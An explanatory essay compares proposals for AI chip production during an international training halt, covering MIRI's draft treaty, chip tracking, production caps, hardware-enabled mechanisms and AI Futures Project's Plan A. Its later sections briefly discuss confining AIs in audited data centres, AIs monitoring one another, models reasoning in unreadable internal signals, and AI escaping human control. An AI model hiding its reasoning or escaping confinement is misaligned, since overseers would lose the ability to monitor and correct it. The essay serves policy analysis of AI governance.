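# Making AI Chips During a Training Halt: Keep Producing Checkable Hardware or Freeze Production

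## What a training halt leaves undecided about chip production

An **AI chip**, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for training and running large AI models. Developers train a model by running many thousands of these chips together for months, then use the same kind of chip to get answers from the finished model, which is called **inference**. A **training halt** is an agreed ban on training models with more than a set amount of computation that still lets people run existing models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives the usual reasons for a halt: loss of control over AI systems, misuse by people seeking new weapons, war between rival states, and extreme concentration of power. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards advanced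 AI as a threat to human survival.

A training halt bans one use of AI chips, but governments would still have to decide whether factories should keep making them. Some authors would let production continue if inspectors can track every new chip, or if the chips can report their location or limit their own use. Checkable hardware would then gradually replace the old stock. Others would stop production, because chips made during the halt would speed up AI development as soon as the halt ended or broke down.

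No training halt is in force. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for coordination to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), while Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

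None of this limits training or chip production. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies made their own commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed, but company promises do not bind governments. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also counts new US curbs on AI chips among the strains on the current détente between the US and China.

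### Why the factories would keep running

People would keep using existing models during a halt, and running those models takes chips. Chips were already in short supply in the spring of 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Anthropic had tightened limits on how much customers could use its Claude models at peak hours. Renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier, although computing power normally gets cheaper as better hardware arrives. CNAS attributes the shortage to training, research and inference together without giving a breakdown, so its report doesn't show how far orders would fall if large training runs stopped. Some demand would disappear, but companies that already ration access to their models would still have plenty of use for new chips.

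Operators also order chips to replace old ones, because chips fail and newer ones do more work for the same electricity. They can delay replacement for a while. Meta said in 2026 that it would keep some older data centres running longer than planned because it could not get new servers fast enough.

A halt would also leave open what happens to the commitments that chipmakers and their customers have already made. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and customers have booked the most advanced production line at TSMC, the leading manufacturer, through 2028. A halt agreed in 2027 would therefore begin with factories half built and orders unfilled. Output might drop even without a ban on production, because chipmakers fear a sudden fall in demand. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said that he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, and memory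 makers remember earlier gluts that bankrupted their competitors. A government that wanted production to stop could hardly rely on this caution, but the same caution might leave a government that wanted governable chips with nobody willing to invest in them.

The timing of the decision matters because output grows fast. According to CNAS, the amount of AI computing power produced more than triples each year. If it exactly tripled, each year's output would be about twice that of all earlier years combined.

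### How an AI chip is made

The work runs through five steps, and at most of them a handful of firms dominate.

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips for sale, and Broadcom designs Google's chips, called TPUs. These companies send their designs to fabrication plants, or fabs, run by other companies, where machines print the designs onto discs of silicon called wafers. Workers then cut each wafer into logic dies, the parts of the chip that do the calculating.

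TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Its fabs depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a web supplement to the MIRI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a 200-ton machine about as big as a school bus, with a price in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The supplement estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain.

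TSMC's 3-nanometre line makes Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7. It has run near or above its planned capacity since late 2025, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand for advanced chips was about three times what the company could produce.

The second major component is high-bandwidth memory, a vertical stack of memory dies. It feeds data to the logic die fast enough to keep it busy, which matters especially for inference. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the memory business, which had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so every expansion for AI reduces the supply for phones and laptops. Some memory prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage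 could last until 2030.

Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks on a single base. Nearly every major AI chip is packaged with TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) process. Packaging was the production step with the most limited capacity in 2023. The shortage has eased since, but it reportedly still led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million.

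In the last step, server assembly, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the finished chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks for data centres. Many more companies can do this than can fabricate a logic die, so it is best to count chips earlier, at the fab or the packaging plant. China has its own smaller supply chain, in which Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC fabricates them. An agreement about production would have to cover the plants in that chain as well as TSMC's.

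### One data centre under a halt

Suppose a company owns a data centre with 100,000 H100s. If Anyone Builds It gives a mid-2025 price of about $30,000 per chip, so the chips alone cost about $3 billion. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed stocks into **H100-equivalents**, in which a newer chip that does the work of four H100s counts as four. The company has reported the site to the other parties and opened it to their monitoring, which makes it a **declared data centre**. It may use existing models to answer customers' questions around the clock, but it may not train a new model above the limit.

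That limit is a number of **FLOP**, or arithmetic operations on a chip, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Keep the Future Human's *Chapter 8*, part of an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a hard cap of 10²⁷ FLOP (a one followed by 27 zeros) on the computation that goes into any model's output. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, the whole site performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches the cap after 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

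If the company buys new chips during the halt until the site holds 300,000 H100-equivalents, all serving customers' requests, it breaks no rule, but the same forbidden run would now take only about 96 days. **Hardware overhang** is computing power that builds up in this way while its use for training is restricted, and that its owners could use at once if the restriction ended. The danger is greatest in a **breakout**, in which a party leaves the agreement, openly or in secret, to build banned AI before others can respond. The others would have about three months to react to the larger site, compared with more than nine for the smaller one.

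MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods points out that most chips that run AI models can also train them, so counting chips would not reveal a forbidden run. Inspectors need evidence of how the chips are used. They could require the company to log what its chips do and then re-run a sample of the work on hardware that both sides trust. They could measure power draw and network traffic, since a large training run needs chips to exchange data at very high rates. They could also cap those rates.

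The H100s in this example are **legacy chips**, meaning AI chips without built-in features that an outsider could rely on. A **hardware-enabled mechanism** is a feature, in the chip or attached to it, that proves something about the chip's location or use or restricts that use. A **governable chip** is one made with mechanisms that an outsider can rely on. The two mechanisms that come up most often are **location verification**, which checks where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to servers at known places, and **chip licensing**, which lets a chip work fully only while it holds a valid authorisation that expires unless renewed.

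The company could become easier to check in two ways. A **retrofit** would add monitoring devices or new firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) to the H100s it already has. **Fleet turnover** would gradually replace those chips with new, governable ones, and would require factories to keep producing.

A ban on training may also be too narrow. Barnett and colleagues observe that if developers have already trained dangerous systems, limits on training come too late and governments would have to restrict inference. Aguirre proposes such a limit, a maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second for a running model. Under such rules, new chips would be a concern even if nobody used them for training.

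### Four options

Governments could let production continue but require factories to make only approved designs, up to an agreed number, and suppliers to record where each chip went. Barnett and colleagues list all of these measures among their tools for a halt, along with checks that new chips carry the required mechanisms. The total stock of chips would still grow, or at least old chips would be replaced, but the agreement would set how fast this happened, and the share of governable chips would rise.

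A more permissive option is to expand production and send the new chips to data centres that the rival powers audit jointly. This approach relies mainly on the data centres and their inspectors as the safeguard, so the number of chips matters less as long as nearly all of them end up inside. The main plan of this type is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

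Governments could also stop production. Barnett and colleagues call this a Chip Production Moratorium and aim it at hardware that does not exist yet. They cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Rival states would only have to verify that nobody is making new cutting-edge AI chips, which Barnett and colleagues think each could easily do on its own. Not all fabs would have to close, since they share equipment with the makers of phone and computer chips. If Anyone Builds It describes it as feasible to let that work continue while checking that it produces no specialised AI chips.

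Finally, governments could focus on monitoring the chips that already exist, through inspections, logs and retrofits. If that worked, they could verify the halt without new chips, and they would not have to close factories for lack of a way to verify it. They could then decide whether to continue production on other grounds, such as cost or how much computing power they were willing to allow. This option is easy to combine with the other three, and Barnett and colleagues treat control of existing chips as a helpful, though perhaps not necessary, addition to their moratorium. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, however, checking what today's chips are doing requires someone inside the data centre taking measurements, whereas remote checks could be enough for new chips designed with verification in mind.

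## The case for continuing production under tracking and a cap

The fullest plan for keeping chip factories open during a halt comes from the same MIRI team that described the production moratorium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, each with explanatory notes. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

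The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an older model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could legally train it again. The data centre with 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach Aguirre's much higher cap, but could pass the draft's limit within hours. A monthly inspection could easily miss such a run, so the draft requires continuous monitoring of every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of exactly 16, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

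Two bodies would run the agreement, and their voting rules would greatly affect the factories. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips and organise inspections, but either council member could veto its decisions.

### Article VI, from the factory to the data centre

Under Article VI, production monitoring starts with the fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory and continues through testing, packaging and server assembly. Inspectors then follow each new chip through sale and transport until its owner installs it in a declared data centre.

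The draft leaves the methods to an annex that is still to be written. MIRI's Aaron Scher has suggested that inspectors might install cameras, count components at different stages of production, and check that defective parts are properly thrown away. The last check matters because a factory could otherwise report good dies as scrap and sell them secretly. Scher expects monitoring to catch "effectively all newly produced chips". As a precedent, the draft cites the 1987 INF Treaty, which let inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving former missile plants. The draft acknowledges that chips are harder to check, because it is difficult to tell a chip's function from the outside.

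A plant must stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot track its output or have not yet started to, and it must wait for the technical body to declare the monitoring acceptable before it resumes. Article V gives governments 120 days to register and gather their existing chips, but Article VI has no grace period, so read literally it would stop AI chip production everywhere on the first day, except at plants where inspectors had already set up. Washington could also use its veto to keep a SMIC plant closed, and Beijing a TSMC plant, by refusing to accept that the tracking was good enough.

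Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan could likewise declare itself bound by the AI agreement and admit inspectors. However, the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing, so information about Taiwan's most valuable factories would go to a government that claims its territory.

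The rules on sales depend on what is for sale and who is buying:

| Item | Sale between members | Sale to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs unanimous approval from the Executive Council | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Needs approval, and tracked |

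For China, the first row would be a major gain. The United States now restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Under Article VI, those companies could normally buy the chips for use in monitored data centres, though an American veto would still be possible.

The rule on equipment is stricter because a chip lasts only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for many. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build its own supply chain and then leave. Their rule would also let the United States keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China for as long as the agreement lasted. China would gain access to chips but not to the best equipment for making them, so its negotiators might well object.

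### The production cap

The last paragraph of Article VI lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses, but prevent stockpiles that would help a country build superintelligence quickly after withdrawing. The draft doesn't specify a number, and because the council acts only by consensus, either the United States or China could block a cap. Production is unlimited until both agree to one, though tracking is compulsory from the start.

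A cap of this kind could cut output by about four-fifths in its first year. Suppose production has tripled every year and each chip is used for four years. When the halt began, about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power would be less than a year old, and only about 2.5 percent would need replacing in the first year. If the council allowed another 10 percent for growth, factories could produce computing power equal to 12.5 percent of the existing stock, down from 67 percent the year before.

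Permitted output would climb back to its old level or above in the fourth year, when the chips from the last boom year would wear out together. Factories would have to sit largely idle for two years and then restart. Chipmakers that already fear a collapse in demand might close plants instead. If governments paid to keep the plants ready, they would preserve the spare capacity that the cap is supposed to prevent.

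The cap's effect also depends on its unit of measurement. The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents but describes the cap only as a limit on the production of "AI chips". If the council counted chips, a company could exchange 100,000 H100s for 100,000 newer chips that each did the work of four, quadrupling its computing power while officially only replacing old equipment. Article VIII would limit this over time by restricting research into faster or more efficient AI chips, but designs finished before the halt would still be available.

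Article VI also does not require an owner to destroy an old chip before receiving a new one. Article V keeps retired and broken chips under the same controls as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, so they would not disappear from the records. But an owner could keep using old chips alongside their replacements, and a cap sized for replacement would then let the total stock grow steadily. Negotiators could fix both problems by setting the cap in H100-equivalents and allowing replacements only in exchange for destroyed chips.

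Production limits are more central to the "Compute Pause Button", which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Governments would agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip, divide production quotas among the countries that make these chips, and license each manufacturer. Factories would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with actual output and shipping data. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its licence, or its access to lithography machines and design software.

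One of their models is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on projected legitimate use. A similar quota for AI chips might hardly restrain production, because legitimate demand for running AI models is enormous, as the current shortage shows. MIRI's cap, by contrast, is meant to limit what a country could do after leaving the agreement, which could require a much lower number. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let governments adjust quotas for risk and existing stockpiles, but do not explain how to set a quota when demand and safety call for different numbers.

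### Why the drafters would keep the factories open

Scher and colleagues favour continuing production mainly because they expect large benefits from using the chips to run existing AI models. They also think monitoring would disturb the rest of the industry very little, because inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

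The draft also makes access to chips an incentive to join. Members could make and own them under monitoring without fearing a hostile response. Outsiders would have trouble buying them and, if there were credible evidence that they were working towards superintelligence, could face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. MIRI argues elsewhere that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could make a halt effective even if some countries stayed out. Continued production would strengthen the coalition's position, because if it stopped making chips, it could offer new members only a share of an ageing stock.

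A legal market might also reduce smuggling. A reader suggested that drug cartels could acquire chips that a halt had made useless. MIRI's Scher replied that owners would still have legal uses for them, so he expected the market to stay strong, though weaker than today's. This argument mainly supports letting people use chips, and it supports making more only if the new ones are as hard to steal as inspectors hope.

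The authors would consider banning all new AI chips if monitoring factories and preventing smuggling proved impossible. A ban would leave fewer chips to divert, but it would give up the benefits of using new ones, and inspectors would still have to confirm that plants had closed or switched to other products. *Article VI* from If Anyone Builds It, an earlier version of the draft, contains the same fallback.

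This makes the gap between MIRI's draft and a production freeze smaller than it first appears. Under the draft, a factory that inspectors cannot track stays shut, and if tracking failed everywhere, production would end. But the fallback deals only with chips that go missing. Even with perfect tracking, the number of chips in declared data centres could double repeatedly, and many supporters of a freeze fear that growth. Only the draft's optional cap would limit it. The draft acknowledges that leaving chips in place could shorten the time needed for a breakout, and describes its plan as a compromise between safety and political viability that may not strike the best balance.

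### Allowing only chips with specified mechanisms

New chips would not need special features under MIRI's draft. Article VII lists hardware-enabled mechanisms as one of several ways to check how chips are used, along with others such as on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues still begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms later, so that owners could use their chips for more purposes with fewer inspections. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. A factory could therefore keep making today's designs as long as inspectors knew where every chip went.

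The draft is not entirely consistent about this. Its notes on whistleblowers list chips made "without mandated security features" as an example violation of Article VI, but Article VI mandates no such features. The example may refer to a later, stricter version of the rule.

Barnett and colleagues list tools for a halt, including such a rule, which would let factories make only AI chips with specified mechanisms. They also grade the technology for each tool as of mid-2025. They rated it "high" for tracking chip shipments and for verifiably shutting down factories, meaning that no technical obstacles remained. They rated it "medium" for inspecting working factories and "low" for verifying the mechanisms in new chips. A "low" grade means that a tool lacks even a working prototype or that important details are unsettled.

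How long the rule would delay production depends on what governments specify. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a demanding version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which they expect to take several years of research. A tamper-proof enclosure would contain the AI chip and a small second processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer and can stop the chip if it breaks a rule. A simpler form of chip licensing lets each chip perform a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP) before it needs a new authorisation. Manufacturers could add this through firmware within about a year, but a well-funded state might be able to tamper with it.

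If governments demanded flexHEGs from the first day of a halt, no existing design would qualify, and the rule would in effect freeze production for years, with no fixed end. If they accepted firmware licensing, factories could resume much sooner, but rivals would have less reason to trust the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) avoids this choice by introducing the requirement in stages. The countries in its proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would first control who could obtain advanced chips. In a third phase, they could start requiring features such as location verification or multiparty control, which prevents a large training run from starting until every party has approved it cryptographically.

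A different specification would permit only chips that can run models but not train them. Barnett and colleagues rate this technology "medium", but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, is more doubtful. Some current inference chips lack operations needed for training, and this might stop an opponent with limited skills. A determined state could look for new training methods that don't need the missing operations, and the report warns that a design that withstands this may be "effectively impossible".

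Tracking would still be necessary even if chips had excellent built-in enforcement mechanisms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that before governments could rely on chips locked into complying with an agreement, they would have to find the factories, and perhaps the older data centres too. Otherwise a secret plant could make chips without the lock. The paper also warns that a flaw in the security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. A tracking system is easier to repair, since inspectors can add a camera or change a procedure without touching the chips.

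The three conditions would deal with different kinds of cheating:

| Problem | Tracking new chips | Capping production | Requiring mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone diverts new chips to a secret site | Inspectors should notice that chips are missing | Leaves fewer chips to divert | Chips might reveal the move or stop working |
| A declared data centre starts a banned training run | Does not detect it; inspectors must also check use | Makes the run slower if the site has fewer chips | Chips might record or block the run |
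| The stock in declared data centres keeps growing | Records the growth | Slows it | Does not affect it |
| Someone uses hidden legacy chips | Does not detect it | Does not affect it | Does not affect it |
| A government expels the inspectors and uses its declared chips | Tells other countries how many chips it has | Leaves it with fewer chips | Helps only if the chips still obey their restrictions |

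Scher and colleagues propose a separate search for hidden legacy chips, because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. For new chips, requiring mechanisms would help most in the second and last rows, where knowing a chip's location is not enough. In both cases the owner keeps the chip in its own building and has a strong motive to defeat the mechanism, so the requirement is worth waiting for only if the mechanism can resist a government with time, money and physical access.

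## The case for expanding production inside jointly audited data centres

MIRI's draft treaty tolerates a growing stock of chips in declared data centres. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, depends on that growth. In its year-by-year scenario, the US and Chinese governments take joint control of the chip supply, let production expand, and audit each other's data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo led the team of forecasters that wrote it. They recommend the plan but give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, but he knows of no better one.

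### From the factory to the audited site

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) says the US and Chinese governments would begin with new chips. They would tell the few firms that design and make these chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself, calls this step easy because similar restrictions already exist, and the deal would mainly tighten them and let both countries take part in the auditing.

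Next the governments would count the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that each use a whole power plant's electricity. Investigators would trace the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and the authors expect them to find 98.5 percent of all chips in these ways. Smuggling makes the count harder. Kokotajlo points out that if the Chinese government doesn't know where smuggled chips went, it can't prove that it has declared everything, and a deal could fail even though both sides want it. He would therefore either enforce US export controls properly or repeal them.

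Finally, owners move old and new chips into licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites". Each government may send auditors to the other's sites, where they install monitoring devices and check that nobody has tampered with them.

Data centres that serve customers keep their users' requests private, as they do today, but those that train models must publish logs of their activity as it happens, along with their model designs and training methods, though not the finished models. Kokotajlo prefers this "total research transparency" to periodic government audits because a company could misbehave for a month between visits, and a handful of auditors might not recognise dangerous research. Rival companies, foreign governments and academics would all read the public logs, and some of them would have strong reasons to complain.

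This arrangement still needs technology that can show a private site is only serving customers, since a growing share of the world's chips could be in buildings whose activity the public can't see. Kokotajlo says engineers should be building privacy-preserving auditing tools and devices that restrict existing chips to inference now, among other things.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. For a site with 100,000 H100s, where the chips cost $3 billion, that is about $3 million to $30 million.

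The timetable is more doubtful. Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups developing the technology, says it would take one to two years to get ready. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, according to the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, and work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Friedman also notes that the scenario goes from early prototypes to near-complete worldwide accounting in about three years. Alexander's estimate could still be right for a determined, well-funded effort, but nobody has begun one on that scale. If factories kept expanding while engineers finished the equipment, monitoring in the first years of growth would be weaker than the plan assumes.

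### How Plan A differs from a training halt

Plan A halts training only at the beginning. *Executive summary*, a condensed version of the scenario by the blogger hardlyworking1, describes a temporary worldwide stop to all new training runs while governments declare their chips and negotiate, after which training resumes. Kokotajlo says the plan is in some sense a pause and in some sense not.

| Period in the scenario | AI training | AI chips |
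|---|---|---|
| Start of the deal, around 2029–2030 | All new runs stop temporarily | Governments count existing chips and take control of new ones |
| Early 2030s | Resumes, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together | Production expands and new chips go to audited sites |
| From the mid-2030s | Capability stops rising at about the level of top human experts | Production continues, so that more copies of these AIs can run |
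| Around 2040 | Work on superintelligence begins, if researchers have learned to make it safe | The scenario's slowdown ends |

Existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still train the models during the early 2030s. They would have to stay below the shared ceiling and make their models available to people everywhere. The plan bans an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster.

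The plan also restrains software, but companies may keep looking for better algorithms. They must publish what they find, and the participating countries, which the scenario calls the Consortium, decide which discoveries are too dangerous to use. The authors expect research to slow down, partly because a company earns less from a discovery it can't keep secret. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, warns that the banned techniques would accumulate in public, where anyone who broke the agreement could adopt them almost at once.

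Each government would regulate its own companies while the others watched, with no world regulator to set the rules. AI Futures Project illustrates this with a company that finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. The technique has great economic value, but it undermines safety checks that depend on studying a model before its release, and it could help any secret project. Companies and non-profits around the world soon learn of it from the published logs. In 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo considers what would happen if the company were Chinese and its regulator saw no problem. The United States would object, then perhaps impose tariffs or other penalties. It would threaten the data centres themselves only if it were frightened enough to accept huge losses of its own. His greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Even if auditors report accurately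 what every chip is doing, the two governments could still disagree about whether to allow it.

Chip production would continue even during the pause of the mid-2030s. By then, an AI system could match a top human expert in almost any profession, and each new batch of chips would allow more such systems to run. Kokotajlo expects this AI workforce to double once or twice a year, as fast as factories can make chips and robots. In the scenario, governments find the resulting growth so disruptive that they use tradable permits for computing power and robots to limit the economy to about one doubling a year. Unlike MIRI's proposed cap, this limit is meant to keep an economic boom manageable, and it would allow a vastly larger stock of chips.

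The audited buildings would also confine the AIs. Alexander explains that safety during the pause would depend mainly on this confinement. Network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards would search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies would watch for suspicious behaviour. Researchers would then use billions of expert-level AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts this step. He expects humans and AIs working together to settle on wrong answers, although he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development.

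### Why the authors prefer more chips to better algorithms

AI companies can improve their models by using more computing power or by finding better algorithms. Plan A steers them towards computing power, so that most improvement comes from larger training runs. Kokotajlo's first reason is that he suspects making a familiar kind of model bigger, or running more copies of it, adds only a little risk. The methods researchers developed to understand and control that kind of model might not work on a new kind. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it explains why the plan is more lenient about a tenfold increase in chips than about a new model design.

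The second reason is that safer AI may be less efficient. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. Future models might save computation by reasoning in internal signals that nobody can read. Suppose keeping the reasoning readable meant that AI took ten times as much computation to train and run. Kokotajlo argues that if the stock of chips grew tenfold in a year or two, companies could keep the reasoning readable and lose little time. With a fixed stock, doing so would make them ten times slower.

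The argument works only if companies use the extra computing power for safety. Without limits, they might use it to build a model ten times larger with unreadable reasoning. The shared ceiling and the published logs would have to prevent this. Governments could in principle require readable reasoning without allowing any more chips, but growth makes that requirement easier to meet, which may matter a great deal to the companies and voters who must accept it.

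Chips are also much easier to control than ideas. An algorithm can spread around the world in a day, and nobody can take it back. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, where inspectors can find it. Governments can also remove chips later, and under Plan A, each country would be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed.

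But Kokotajlo doesn't insist on expansion. Tom Davidson of Forethought has suggested reversing the plan, so that governments would restrict new hardware and let software improve. If that agreement failed, a country that wanted to race would first have to build the chips, which takes time. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Davidson's idea was a "very reasonable alternative" and that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres.

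According to hardlyworking1's summary, Thomas Larsen, another co-author, thinks building more data centres is a good idea only if three conditions all hold: rapid growth brings large benefits, for example because secret projects are a serious threat; the monitoring is reliable; and the rivals really could destroy the new chips. A government that doubted either of the last two conditions would have reason to limit production even if it accepted the rest of the plan.

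### Staying ahead of secret projects

The scenario's main example of cheating is a Chinese project hidden beneath a hydroelectric power station. It has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or one for every 400 of the about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. If the declared stock doubled five times and the hidden stock did not grow, the ratio would become one to 12,800. Alexander reports the scenario's estimate that such a project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence.

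A larger declared stock of chips doesn't slow a hidden project, so it helps only if the declared projects use their advantage, for instance to develop defences or to reach safe advanced AI first. Kokotajlo thinks that governments could adjust the pace of the declared projects to keep them in front, whereas under a complete stop a patient hidden project might eventually overtake everyone. He also warns against going too fast, since the hidden project would probably be copying the declared ones. The risk of copying is another reason to favour hardware, because a new chip in an audited building helps only those who are allowed to use it, while a published algorithm helps every cheat who reads it.

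Some critics fear that a small hidden cluster could make a breakthrough within a year or two. Kokotajlo replies that if half a million chips could do this, the giant data centres of today's leading companies could do it in a few months, so the world would be even more dangerous without a deal. This is a good reason to want some agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement should permit more chips. By the same reasoning, a larger declared stock could produce a breakthrough even faster if its owners stopped obeying the rules.

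### Making the deal worth keeping

The authors don't expect any agreement to last for ever. Alexander points to the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted little more than two years. He concludes that governments should aim to get what they want from an AI deal within a decade or two. Algorithms and chips will also improve, until someone could train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's equipment and no inspector could find every machine.

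Steady progress is also meant to give people a reason to support the deal while it lasts. In the scenario, governments sell permits for computing power and robots and pay the proceeds to citizens. Alexander puts the payment at $25,000 per American in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steeply falling prices. Only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs soon afterwards, so most households would depend on the payment. Other countries would receive access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth.

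These sums depend on forecasts of economic growth that many readers reject. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the plan, considers the forecasts too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan could survive with much smaller gains. According to Friedman, the authors estimate a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years, even with the boom. If that is right, expansion has to be judged largely by what would happen to the chips after a collapse.

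### The balance between the United States and China

The authors expect China to accept the deal because it is behind. In the scenario, the United States has better AI and far more chips in 2029, and its lead is set to grow. AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the present course is terrible for China and that its leaders will realise this as AI improves. Alexander describes the deal as an enforced tie, which suits China because it is losing.

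For the same reason, Washington might refuse. Friedman objects that Plan A would give Chinese companies American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the front. A deal that preserved the American lead would solve that problem, but Beijing would see it as containment. Monitoring can't resolve this disagreement over terms, because it can only show each side whether the other is keeping its promises.

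The plan is partly meant to let others catch up, so that many companies in many countries reach a similar level. The fear is that a single company or government with much better AI could dominate everyone else. Kokotajlo tells American officials that their lead might not benefit the United States as a whole. He warns that whoever controlled the first superintelligence could use it to end American democracy, that the AI might escape control altogether, and that China might start a war rather than accept defeat. He admits that the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, since leaders who are ahead tend to think things are going well.

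Kokotajlo also argues that much Chinese progress comes from copying American work, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own industry first, perhaps by requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, and then invite China to follow. His argument about copying addresses the fear that China would race ahead while the United States held back. It is a weaker reply to Friedman, because if Chinese companies learn mainly by copying, requiring American companies to publish their methods would help Chinese companies catch up sooner.

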